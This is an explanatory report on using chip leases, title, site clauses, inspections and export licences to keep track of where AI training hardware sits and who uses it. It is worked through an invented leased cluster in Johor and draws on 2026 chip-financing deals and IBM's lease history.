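# Contractual and Physical Controls on Where AI Computing Hardware Is Located

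## Why the location and ownership of AI chips matter

Contractual and physical controls on AI hardware let a company that supplies AI chips, or a government behind it, keep some say over those chips after they reach a customer. The company gives up most of that say if it sells a chip, but if it leases the chip, it can remain the legal owner, name the building where the chip must stay, require its return, and collect it or cut the customer off if the customer breaks the terms. Leasing is an ordinary business practice, but it interests governments and AI safety researchers because training a very large AI system takes thousands of chips, so whoever knows where the chips are and who controls them has a fair chance of knowing who could be training such a system.

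In an invented example, a provider supplies 10,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia) on a four-year lease to a cloud operator in Johor, the Malaysian state that faces Singapore. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips cost $300 million. The location is realistic, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, counts two sites in Johor among the 99 AI data centres it covers.

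### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can run side by side. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images, suit this work well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the current era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers first used GPUs for training. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the hardware's capacity and the amount of calculation done with it.

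H100-class chips are commonly installed eight to a server, a box that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Each server draws about 10.2 kilowatts. The Johor order therefore comes to 1,250 servers, which would draw nearly 13 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. Servers joined by a fast enough network form a cluster, which can work on one problem as if it were a single machine.

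Training an AI model depends on a fast network between chips. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly using examples. Each chip works on a share of the examples or of the model, and the chips must pool their results before the next adjustment. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers usually put the chips in one building or on one campus. Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Separate copies hardly need to communicate, but a popular service still needs thousands of chips because it runs many copies at once.

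Developers use so many chips for training because more compute has reliably produced more capable models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run uses 40% of each chip's capacity, the Johor cluster's 10,000 H100s do roughly 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The Johor cluster would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A run ten times larger would take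 most of a year.

The Johor fleet is small by the standards of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100's. The world's total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The fleet is therefore too small to change who leads the field, but large enough to train a model that a regulator would want to know about.

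Large training runs could become less dependent on large sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could let groups of about 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres as long as nobody forbids them. Someone evading a ban, however, would have a reason to accept the inefficiency of distributed training.

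### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Anyone with a copy of a program, dataset or trained model can make another at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the other copies intact. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, but failed. Chips are harder to duplicate because making them takes a factory. Computing capacity that one person is using is also unavailable to anyone else.

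Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because outsiders can detect large clusters, the holder can exclude people from them, anyone can measure their capacity, and very few companies control the supply. Their argument is good in general, but some of it applies only loosely to a cluster the size of the one in Johor.

Large AI data centres are easier to detect than small ones. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing power capacity, more than the average electricity draw of San Diego. Researchers at Epoch AI find data centres through company announcements, permits and satellite pictures. Where they do not know the number of chips, they estimate the power from the visible cooling equipment, and they expect the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the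 true figure about 80% of the time. They caution that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. The Johor cluster, at 13 megawatts, could fill one hall of a larger building among unrelated tenants, and a satellite picture would show the building but not the arrangement inside.

Sastry and colleagues point out that a user of AI chips must either possess them or rent time on them from someone who does, and that in both cases the possessor can generally keep others out, if only by unplugging the network or power cable. The possessor has this power whether or not it legally owns the chips. An owner whose chips are in someone else's building may eventually get a court to enforce its claim, but it cannot unplug the chips itself. This causes much of the difficulty with using leases to control chips.

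Computing capacity is easy to measure because AI chips come in a limited number of models with known speeds. An inspector who counts 10,000 H100s in a cluster can work out the most it could compute in a month, but not what it actually computed.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues, citing sources from 2021 and 2023, put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. That figure is dated, and global counts now include chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei alongside Nvidia's. Ansari argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is shrinking, while some of the technical mechanisms still need years of development. Ownership, however, has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft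 and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Title, possession and visibility

Owning a chip (title), physically controlling it (possession) and knowing what it is computing (visibility) are separate things.

The AI industry routinely divides the ownership and use of chips among different parties. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the large Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. Outside investors sometimes co-own a cluster through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold the assets of one project. A company that owns its chips outright may have pledged them as collateral for a loan. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds, smaller companies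 that specialise in AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers, so the chips' owner may be two contracts away from the party that knows what they are used for.

Suppose the provider simply sells the 10,000 chips to the Johor operator. Title passes, and the operator may resell the chips, pledge them or move them, subject to export law. Possession passes too, since the servers stand in the operator's hall behind the operator's locks. So does whatever visibility there is, because the operator assigns the jobs and runs the network. Unless the contract or the chips' software provides otherwise, the provider learns nothing more after the invoice clears. Other arrangements divide things differently:

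| Arrangement | Who has title | Who has possession | Who can see the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Lease, chips in the operator's building | Provider | Operator | Operator |
| Lease, chips in a building the provider runs | Provider | Provider | Operator; the provider can see power and network traffic |
| Remote rental over a network | Provider | Provider | Customer; the provider has usage and billing records |

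The last column is a simplification, because an operator that rents out its chips may know who the customer is and how many chip-hours the customer bought without knowing whether the job was a training run.

Each control on a leased chip tries to preserve all or part of something the provider would give up in a sale. The lease keeps title with the provider. A return clause promises the provider possession later, while keeping the chips in a facility it runs gives it possession now. A location check tells the provider where the chips are but does not give it possession. Measuring use restores some visibility into how the chips are used. A remote cut-off lets the provider deny others use of the chips without possessing them, provided that the operator cannot disable it.

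### Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers

Governments can also restrict where a chip goes and what it is used for after it is sold. An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular party abroad for a stated use, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences for American technology. Sending the chips from the United States to Johor is an export. Shipping them later from Johor to Jakarta is a re-export, which can need American permission even though the chips are moving between two other countries. Handing them to another company in Johor is an in-country transfer, and so is changing what they are used for, even if they never leave their racks. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, with an exclusion for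 qualifying users that have American headquarters or parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Export law developed to control the movement of goods, but renting out computing time does not move any goods. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company that the controls were meant to exclude could therefore use chips that remained at their licensed location and in the licensed owner's possession. Ansari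 makes the more general point that export controls presuppose that someone can check the end use and the end user after the sale, but provide no means of doing so.

### Unmonitored large-scale use

Large-scale use here means a training run or an inference service big enough to interest a regulator, such as a training run near the 10^25-operation threshold in the EU's law. It is unmonitored when nobody outside the group doing it can tell that it is happening. Someone might move the Johor chips to an unknown address. The operator might keep them in place but rent them to a customer hidden behind a shell company. Or outsiders might know the address and the customer but not check whether the customer is serving a chatbot or training a new model. None of this is necessarily illegal, and a company may keep a training run quiet for ordinary commercial reasons.

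Governments worry about what large training runs could produce, and for whom. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, lists mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of novel biological weapons among the possible misuses. The argument for monitoring training in particular is that it is easier to detect than later use. Once a model exists, thieves can steal its weights, or its developer can publish them, and each copy then runs on few enough chips to escape notice. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks.

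Scher and Thiergart consider what governments would need if they agreed to limit large training runs but did not trust one another. They would first have to locate the chips, then verify that the known chips were not being used for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few factories make the chips. They are concerned with evasion by well-resourced states, which would be much harder to prevent than evasion by a cloud operator that owes rent. Current law requires far less. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report, so even these lesser requirements depend on trust.

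Compute is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Some narrow models, in biology for example, may be hazardous after comparatively little training, so even a perfect record of every large cluster would miss them. The record would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

### Aims that can conflict

The same lease clause may serve a business, a defence ministry and a safety researcher, who want different things from it. The provider wants its rent and the return of $300 million worth of hardware after four years. It may have no commercial reason to care what the customer trains. A national-security official cares chiefly about who the customer is, which is why the US licence requirement for Malaysia can exempt users whose parent companies are American. That exemption makes little sense to a safety researcher, because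 an American company's secret training run might be as hazardous as anyone else's.

Governments also have commercial aims. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule, it committed both to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes and to stopping uses that threaten national security. According to CNAS, these aims conflict because export controls must be far-reaching to be effective, but far-reaching controls hurt American chip firms, encourage others to build supply chains without them, and risk alienating partner countries. A Malaysian official might reasonably question whether a foreign company should be able to switch off a data centre in Johor.

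Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) observe in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware mechanisms for monitoring the largest models could also be used to surveil people who use the chips for legitimate purposes. If the Johor operator rents to a hospital and a bank, monitoring detailed enough to detect a hidden training run might reveal a good deal about them to the provider.

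## Kinds of lease and who keeps title

A chip supplier can sell its chips for cash, sell them on credit, or lease them on terms that leave it with more or less of an owner's rights and risks. Its control over the chips grows roughly in that order. The contract's name is a poor guide to that control, because a contract called a "lease" can leave the supplier with little more than a lender's rights. It helps to ask who loses money when the chips fall in value, since that party usually has the strongest reason to care where they are.

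### From outright sale to operating lease

In an outright sale, the Johor operator gets both title and possession, and bears all of the chips' depreciation. The provider may still have some leverage, because the operator will want repairs and software updates, but there is no date on which the provider can ask for the chips back.

In a sale on secured credit, the operator owns the chips from the start and pays over several years. The seller, or a bank, takes a security interest, which is a right to seize and sell the chips if the operator stops paying. The creditor can also enforce the operator's promises in the loan agreement, such as keeping the chips insured and not moving them without consent, but those promises lapse when the operator repays the debt. The operator bears any loss in the chips' value unless it defaults, when the chips may be worth less than the remaining debt and leave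 the creditor short. Some sellers write that they "retain title" until the last instalment. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind the commercial law of the US states, that clause gives the seller only a security interest once the buyer has the goods.

Under a finance lease the provider keeps formal title while the operator holds the chips and pays rent that covers nearly their whole price, with interest. US accounting rules put a lease in this class if it meets any one of five conditions:

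- title passes to the lessee at the end;
- the lessee has an option to buy that it is reasonably certain to use;
- the term covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life;
- the rents, discounted to today's money and added to any residual value the lessee guarantees, come to substantially all of the asset's value (accountants commonly use 90%);
- the asset is so specialised that the lessor could do nothing else with it afterwards.

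The lessee bears most of the hardware's fall in value. The lessor can enforce clauses about the site during the term, but at the end it gets back hardware that the rent has already paid for, if it gets anything back. Under US commercial law, the lessor may not even count as the owner. The Uniform Commercial Code treats a lease as a security interest, whatever the parties called it, if the lessee cannot cancel and can buy the chips at the end for a nominal sum. A lessor that failed to register its claim could then rank behind other creditors if the lessee went bankrupt. Malaysian law might use a different test, which a provider relying on title in Johor would need to know.

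Under an operating lease, the provider expects to get the chips back while they still have much of their value, and it bears the loss if they are worth less than expected. It therefore has its own reasons to inspect the chips and to object if they are moved. When the term ends, it can renew the lease, lease the chips to somebody else, sell them or scrap them. Of the arrangements listed, only an operating lease gives the provider this recurring choice of who uses the chips next, which is useful to anyone interested in control.

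### The Johor rent

Residual value is what the hardware is worth when the lease ends. The lessor has to estimate it at the start, because the rent must cover the value the chips lose during the lease.

Suppose the Johor lessor needs a return of 8.5% a year. That is the rate on the riskiest notes in a large 2026 deal to finance chips for Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*. Suppose also that the lessor expects the chips to fetch 30% of their price, or $90 million, after four years. If the operator pays once at the end of each year,

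annual rent = (price − residual ÷ 1.085⁴) × 0.085 ÷ (1 − 1.085⁻⁴).

The $90 million due in four years is worth about $65 million today. The rent has to recover the other $235 million with interest, which takes $71.8 million a year. Different guesses give different rents:

| Expected residual | Annual rent | Share of price the rents repay, in today's money | Class under the 90% test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
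| Nothing | $91.6 million | 100% | Finance lease |
| $30 million | $85.0 million | 93% | Finance lease |
| $90 million | $71.8 million | 78% | Operating lease |
| $150 million | $58.5 million | 64% | Operating lease |

At $71.8 million, the operator pays about 82 cents per chip per hour. In a blog post about financing, NVIDIA puts the price of a one-year H100 rental at about $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. The difference has to cover electricity, the building, staff and idle time, but it leaves room for a profit.

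A lessor that expects a high residual value can offer a low rent, so competition for customers encourages lessors to estimate high. Chipmakers have reason to encourage this too, since low rents help them sell chips. Nvidia points out that customers still use its A100 chip commercially six years after its introduction, and argues that the chip's working life could approach a decade. Jack Ablin of Cresset, which invests in Nvidia, is more skeptical of computing hardware as security for a loan. He told Mint's *Why Wall Street and Nvidia are building an exotic money pipeline* that it has historically had "the shelf life of lettuce". *AI chip financing*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, adds that the rental prices come from a period of exceptional demand and that nobody has tested the assumptions over a full market cycle.

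If the guess of $90 million proves wrong, the lessor's incentive to recover the chips changes. Suppose they will sell for only $30 million, and collecting, testing and shipping them costs $10 million. The lessor is already $60 million short of its plan, and getting the chips back is worth $20 million to it, so it should accept if the operator offers $25 million to keep them. If the chips will instead sell for $150 million, the lessor has a strong reason to track down every missing server. By that point the lessor will compare the market price with the cost of collection, and the number in the contract will hardly matter.

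Chips don't slow down as their price falls. After four years, the owner of the Johor cluster might be glad to get rid of it, but it could still reach the EU's compute threshold in about a month, barring failures. The cluster would matter less in a race with newer hardware, but just as much to a regulator with a fixed compute threshold.

### Purchase options

Many equipment leases give the lessee an option to buy at the end of the term or earlier. If the Johor operator exercises that option, it takes title to the chips, the lease ends, and the lessor loses its right to have them returned. The parties could write new restrictions into the bill of sale, but the lessor would then have only the owner's promise, as it would after an outright sale. Export rules would still apply, as they would after any sale.

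The option's purchase price affects which chips the provider loses. Suppose the operator may buy the chips for $90 million when the lease ends. If they are worth $150 million by then, it will buy them and gain $60 million. If they are worth $30 million, it will return them. The provider therefore recovers the chips only when demand for them is weak. An option to buy at market price removes the operator's bargain, but the provider still loses control of the chips if the operator buys them.

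A provider that wants to keep control of its chips would have to leave out purchase options, and customers would want something in exchange. This might be lower rent, or a right to swap old chips for newer ones during the term, which Pinsent Masons lists among the points lessees should negotiate. A swap would also suit the provider, since it brings the old chips back early and puts the customer on a new lease.

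### A chip lease in 2026

In the large chip leases of 2026, the lessor is often a special-purpose company set up by investment firms, rather than the chipmaker or a cloud company. The firms put in some of their own money, and the company borrows the rest, buys chips from the manufacturer and leases them to the user. The rent pays interest and gradually repays the lenders. Pinsent Masons puts typical loan terms at three to five years and expects the debt to come in layers, with senior lenders accepting a lower return because junior lenders take losses first. Proceeds from selling the chips at the end go to any lenders still owed money, then to the company's owners.

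In this arrangement, the manufacturer sells the hardware outright, and the company that acquires title may have no staff who have ever run a data centre.

The Anthropic deal of June 2026 followed this pattern. The Chinese financial journalist 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, working from Bloomberg's reporting, describes a vehicle that raised about $35 billion to buy tensor processing units (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic. TPUs are AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts the purchase at about one gigawatt of hardware, or roughly a million chips. It says the parties used the vehicle because Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow that much from banks, while Google and Broadcom did not want the chips on their balance sheets.

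Banks bought $6 billion of the senior notes and other investors took $24 billion more at 5.75%. A junior layer of $4.5 billion paid 8.5%. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, contributed $800 million of equity, about 2% of the total. According to 董, this effectively made Atlas the owner of the vehicle, which owned the chips.

Press accounts disagree about what Broadcom promised. The Paypers, also following the Financial Times, reports that Broadcom promised to cover interest on the senior notes if Anthropic fell short. 董 describes a much larger promise, under which the vehicle sells the chips if Anthropic stops paying for a certain period, and Broadcom pays the senior lenders whatever they are still owed. If Anthropic stopped paying at the start and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders $10 billion, and the junior lenders and Atlas would get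 nothing. The Decoder puts Broadcom's exposure at about $30 billion of the purchase, which matches the total of the two senior layers. The larger promise therefore seems more likely, though only the signed agreement could confirm it.

Either promise made the notes safer and cheaper. The larger one also affects who ends up with the chips, because the remedy for a default is to sell them. The buyer would owe nothing under Anthropic's lease, and the vehicle would have a duty to its lenders to get a good price. It would have to choose a buyer allowed under export law, but would otherwise have no obvious reason to turn down a higher bid from a customer who wants privacy.

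Under an operating lease, the lessor usually bears the risk that the asset will lose value, but a residual-value guarantee can shift that risk to the lessee. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl for a data-centre project in Louisiana. Meta took a four-year lease with four-year renewals and a guaranteed residual value, and the structure qualified as an operating lease. According to 董, Meta, the lessee, provided the protection against a fall in the asset's value. A regulator would therefore be wrong to assume that every operating lessor bears that risk and watches its property accordingly.

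### Nvidia's financing plan and the 25%

In August 2026 Nvidia announced memoranda of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. Gillespie (2026) reported in Fortune that lenders would take computing hardware as collateral. The memoranda are non-binding (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion*), and the partnerships are subject to final agreements, according to the joint press release that Brookfield published. Nvidia says the financing platforms are designed to raise the $500 billion over time, and that the sum is neither a single fund nor a commitment to any one customer.

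The firms had raised no money under the plan when Mint reported on it that week. A later reconstruction, 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), calls the $500 billion a round number of unclear origin. It reports that Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo had worked on the idea for months with little progress before Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, decided to make it public. Nvidia brought in the other three firms only days before the announcement.

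The plan does not have to produce leases, because Mint describes loans secured on hardware that the customer is either buying or leasing. If the customer buys the hardware, it gets title on the first day and the investors have only a secured lender's claim.

Nvidia also offered to take some of the risk that its chips lose value. Accounts of that offer differ enough to matter to a lessor. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that in some cases it "may provide a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25% of an opportunity". Nvidia will assess each project separately. Pinsent Masons read this as a commitment that leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease. According to the headline in 金融界, Nvidia is guaranteeing up to 25% of the chips' residual value.

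Suppose the Johor lessor expected $90 million for its chips and gets $60 million:

- If Nvidia had promised that the chips would keep 25% of their price, the floor would be $75 million and Nvidia would owe $15 million.
- If it had promised to cover up to 25% of the expected residual, its limit would be $22.5 million, and it would owe all of that.
- If it had promised to cover any shortfall up to 25% of the whole $300 million transaction, it would owe the full $30 million.

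Nvidia's wording seems more like a limit on its share of a project than a minimum price for chips. But Nvidia does not define "an opportunity", which could include networking equipment or a building as well as chips, and by saying "may" it commits to nothing. No lessor could count on any of these payments without a signed agreement for its own project.

Nvidia's larger signed guarantees concern buildings and power. Its quarterly report, filed on 26 August, lists a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion: $3.5 billion for AI cloud companies' data-centre leases and $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that an affiliate of OpenAI will rent (Nvidia, 2026). The Ohio agreement is called a "residual value guaranty", as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* notes, but it covers the site's construction, power and transmission costs and is unrelated to the 25%.

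### IBM's leases

For decades, IBM leased its punched-card tabulating machines, and later its early computers, and refused to sell them. Because it kept title to nearly all the machines it supplied, it chose who used each machine next and could set conditions on its use.

One condition of IBM's leases was that customers use only IBM-made cards in the machines. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936) under the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute. The Act forbids leases that bar the lessee from using a competitor's goods where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. IBM argued that poor cards would make its machines malfunction. The Court replied that IBM could require cards to meet the necessary specifications, whoever made them. A lessor could still restrict use to protect its machine, but IBM could not use its ownership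 of the machines to capture the market in cards.

The Justice Department sued IBM again in 1952, this time over its hold on the whole tabulating-machine business. They settled with a consent decree, which the court entered on 25 January 1956. The decree required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, and to set sale terms that did not push customers back towards leasing. IBM also had to supply parts and repairs to owners of its machines.

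In the 1960s independent leasing companies bought IBM computers and undercut IBM's rents by assuming that the machines would stay useful for longer than IBM assumed. Several of them lost heavily when IBM brought out its next generation and the old machines fell in value. IBM had no say over who used the computers it had sold to these companies.

A chipmaker with Nvidia's market share would run into the same antitrust law if it refused to sell and filled its leases with restrictions. A lease condition requiring reports of large training runs would be easier to defend than IBM's card rule, because it would not shut out a competitor's product. The 1956 remedy is a greater concern, because if a court gave every customer the right to buy, the chipmaker would lose its control over a chip once a customer bought it, however good the reasons for leasing. A government that wanted chipmakers to lease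 for safety reasons would probably have to require it by legislation.

### Whether a finance vehicle would police use

IBM watched its customers because it made money from what they did with its machines. A special-purpose company receives the same rent whether the Johor operator is running a chatbot or secretly training a model. It might even benefit from the secret training if that makes the operator more willing to pay.

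Lenders do monitor these deals, but the monitoring would not show them what the chips are computing. Clifford Chance describes live reporting on whether a provider of computing capacity is meeting its service levels, with triggers that let lenders stop funding or demand early repayment. It also reports that lenders increasingly look to the customer's contracted payments rather than to the hardware alone, and that some manufacturers now guarantee part of those payments. A lender with a good guarantee has less reason to worry about the chips. According to Mint, investors in the Nvidia plan are counting on another customer to step in quickly if one defaults. That is a sensible way to protect income, and it favours hardware that can move easily from one user to the next.

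The vehicle has reasons to care where the chips are. It cannot sell or re-lease hardware that has disappeared, and a government may seize chips it finds with a prohibited user. Pinsent Masons warn that when the lessor keeps title, it may be unclear who is responsible for export compliance, and the question arises again each time the chips go to a new lessee. They advise settling this in the lease. A well-advised lessor will presumably make the lessee promise to follow the rules and pay for any breach. The lessor could then sue the lessee over a breach, but would still have no information about how the chips are being used.

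So the vehicle's interests fit a control on location fairly well, at least while the chips are valuable, but hardly fit a control on use. Its investors could still be made to care about use. According to Nvidia's filing, its guarantee for the Ohio campus came with a condition that the site host almost only Nvidia's hardware, so a company that takes on enough of the risk can dictate what goes into a building it does not own. Nvidia used that leverage to protect its sales. In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, its chief financial officer at the time, Colette Kress, stressed that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal, though those investors are assessing whether they will get their money back.

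A government could change what lenders assess by making an export licence depend on regular usage reports from the lessee and revoking it if the reports stopped. Losing the licence would put the rent payments at risk, so lenders would want to see that the reports arrived, but they would have much less reason to ask whether the reports were true.

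## Clauses on site, transfer and return

Title to the chips gives the provider little practical control unless the lease also specifies where they stay, who may use them and where they go when the lease ends. There is no standard chip lease from which to take these terms. In July 2026 a partner at Clifford Chance said that deals of this kind had not existed 18 to 24 months earlier and had no established market standard.

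Ordinary equipment leases contain much of what a chip lease needs, and recent loans secured on chips show what terms lenders have obtained. Velo3D's *Master Lease Agreement* (2025) is a general equipment lease from the finance company Varilease to Velo3D, which makes metal 3D printers, and two co-lessees. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) covers a loan of up to $3.1 billion to a subsidiary of CoreWeave, a neocloud, to help it buy GPU servers and other infrastructure. The lenders do not own the servers, but they need much of the information a lessor needs.

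### A named site

Velo3D may not move the equipment from the location in the lease schedule without Varilease's prior written consent, and must keep it in its possession and control. Velo3D has 20 days after written notice to cure many other breaches, but an attempt to remove, sell or sublet the equipment is an immediate default.

The Johor lease would have to specify more than a street address, because one campus can contain several halls with different tenants. It could name the hall and the rack positions. Empty racks, freight papers or a drop in the hall's power use would then be evidence of a move, but someone would have to check for them.

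The clause's effect also depends on who gives consent. A lessor that cares only about rent has little reason to refuse a move to another well-run building. Varilease may assign its lease to a lender or a buyer, so the party that decides may not be the one that signed the lease. A government that wanted the power to refuse moves would have to make its own approval a condition of the lease or of the export licence.

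A clause about "location" may refer to a company's legal location rather than the hardware's. CoreWeave's subsidiary must report any change in its own location as the Uniform Commercial Code defines it, which for a company registered in a US state means that state. The subsidiary could therefore move the servers to another state without triggering this duty.

### Subleases and limits on users

Velo3D may not assign its lease, sublet the equipment or grant anyone rights to it without Varilease's consent. Varilease has the right of first refusal on any sublease, and Velo3D remains liable for the lease even if Varilease approves one.

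A cloud operator could not accept this wording as it stands, because its business is letting other companies use its chips. The Johor lease would have to distinguish between handing over the machines, reserving a large block of them for one customer, and selling computing time by the hour. CoreWeave's loan makes a similar distinction, in that the subsidiary may not lease out or dispose of its assets, apart from listed exceptions, but earns its money by selling services that run on them. A customer that reserves 4,000 chips for six months under a services contract gets nearly everything a sublessee would, except possession.

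Ordinary leases may place few limits on how the lessee uses the equipment. Velo3D's lease allows it "unlimited use" as long as it is not in default, obeys the law and uses the equipment as the manufacturer intended. Some leases name the user. NETL's *JOULE RFP Attachment A*, a lease form from a US energy laboratory's supercomputer procurement, covers equipment that the lessee will install for a particular government end user. Governments can also restrict who uses the hardware. Under a January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register, certain AI chips can be licensed for export to China only if the recipient screens its customers and blocks remote access by unauthorised parties.

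Customer contracts, invoices and bank receipts can show that an operator has broken a limit on users. They are less useful if the customer is a shell company or resells computing time to others. A list of approved customers will also go out of date. In August, CoreWeave (2026) announced another loan with a maturity of about five years, against customer contracts that average three years, so its lenders must expect the chips to change users before the loan is due.

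### Flow-down to subtenants

A flow-down clause requires the lessee to put its own duties into its contracts with the companies below it. Micromart's *Sub-lease Agreement*, a standard form for subletting equipment, fixes the equipment's location and forbids the sublessee to move it without the prior written consent of the sub-lessor, the company in the middle. If the Johor operator used that wording, it could let a sublessee move the equipment without asking the provider.

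The provider also has no contract with the subtenant, so it can usually sue only the operator. It could solve both problems by requiring every subtenant to sign a short undertaking directly with it. A missing signature would then be evidence of a breach, but only if the provider knew the subtenant existed.

US export law already requires limited flow-down. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a party that exports or transfers advanced chips without a licence must warn the recipient that some later changes of use will need permission, and must tell it to follow official guidance on checking customers.

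### Serial numbers, labels and inspections

A serial-number schedule is a list of the leased hardware that both sides can check against what is in the building. CoreWeave's subsidiary must give its lenders the serial numbers of its server racks within 60 days of each borrowing. For individual GPUs, it need only make commercially reasonable efforts to pass on the serial numbers, and only if it receives a document listing them. At four servers to a rack, a rack-level list for Johor would have about 313 entries. That list would still match if someone had replaced the H100s with cheaper chips.

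Ownership labels help warn off buyers and other creditors. Velo3D must attach ownership tags if Varilease asks, and must keep the equipment free of markings that suggest another owner. A thief can peel off a tag, so the provider would want to check the chips' own serial numbers.

Varilease may inspect the equipment and related records at reasonable times after reasonable written notice, subject to Velo3D's reasonable security requirements. Unless CoreWeave's subsidiary is in default, it pays for one visit a year by the lenders' agent. An inspector may also need permission from the building's owner. The subsidiary must try to obtain access agreements from its data-centre landlords within 120 days. A provider would do better to get the landlord's signature before delivering the chips.

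Inspectors can detect a large loss by checking a random sample of servers. Suppose 25 servers, holding 200 chips, are missing from the 1,250 in Johor. An inspector who asks to see 150 servers chosen at random from the schedule has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. If only two are missing, the chance falls to about 23%. These figures assume that the inspector chooses the sample and that the operator cannot bring servers back in time. Under Velo3D's terms, a lessee that refused entry would have 20 days after written notice to remedy the breach, which is long enough to return a lot of missing hardware.

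### Failed and replaced chips

If Varilease decides that an item is beyond repair, the lessee must either replace it with an equivalent machine, which then belongs to Varilease, or pay a set sum. The sum starts at 110% of the original cost and falls by 1.25% a month during the main term. If the 1.25% is a percentage of the original cost, the Johor operator would pay $24,000 for a $30,000 chip that failed after two years.

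After paying, the lessee arranges with its insurer to dispose of the broken item, subject to Varilease's consent. This makes sense for ordinary equipment, because the lessor has been paid. A chip lease should require the lessee to return the broken part, because a repair shop might be able to fix a chip that the operator has written off.

CoreWeave's subsidiary must promptly tell its lenders if a "material portion" of the collateral is damaged or destroyed. Two hundred chips at $30,000 each would equal about 0.2% of the $3.1 billion loan, so their loss might well not count as material. The subsidiary may sell obsolete property in the ordinary course of business, but that exception does not cover GPU servers.

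### Where and how the chips come back

At the end of the lease, Velo3D must remove the equipment, pack it and deliver it at its own expense wherever Varilease chooses. A separate section qualifies both this duty and when the term ends. Varilease can demand the same after a default. A 2015 lease on the filings site CapEdge has nearly identical wording but limits the lessor's choice to the continental United States, which probably also protected the lessee from an expensive delivery.

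The place of return matters because the operator's promises end with the lease. If the provider releases the Johor chips to local dealers, the dealers may sell them in small lots to buyers who have promised the provider nothing. Those buyers could resell them, and within a few months nobody might know where most of the chips were. Export law would still apply to the sales, but the authorities would have to find the chips to enforce it.

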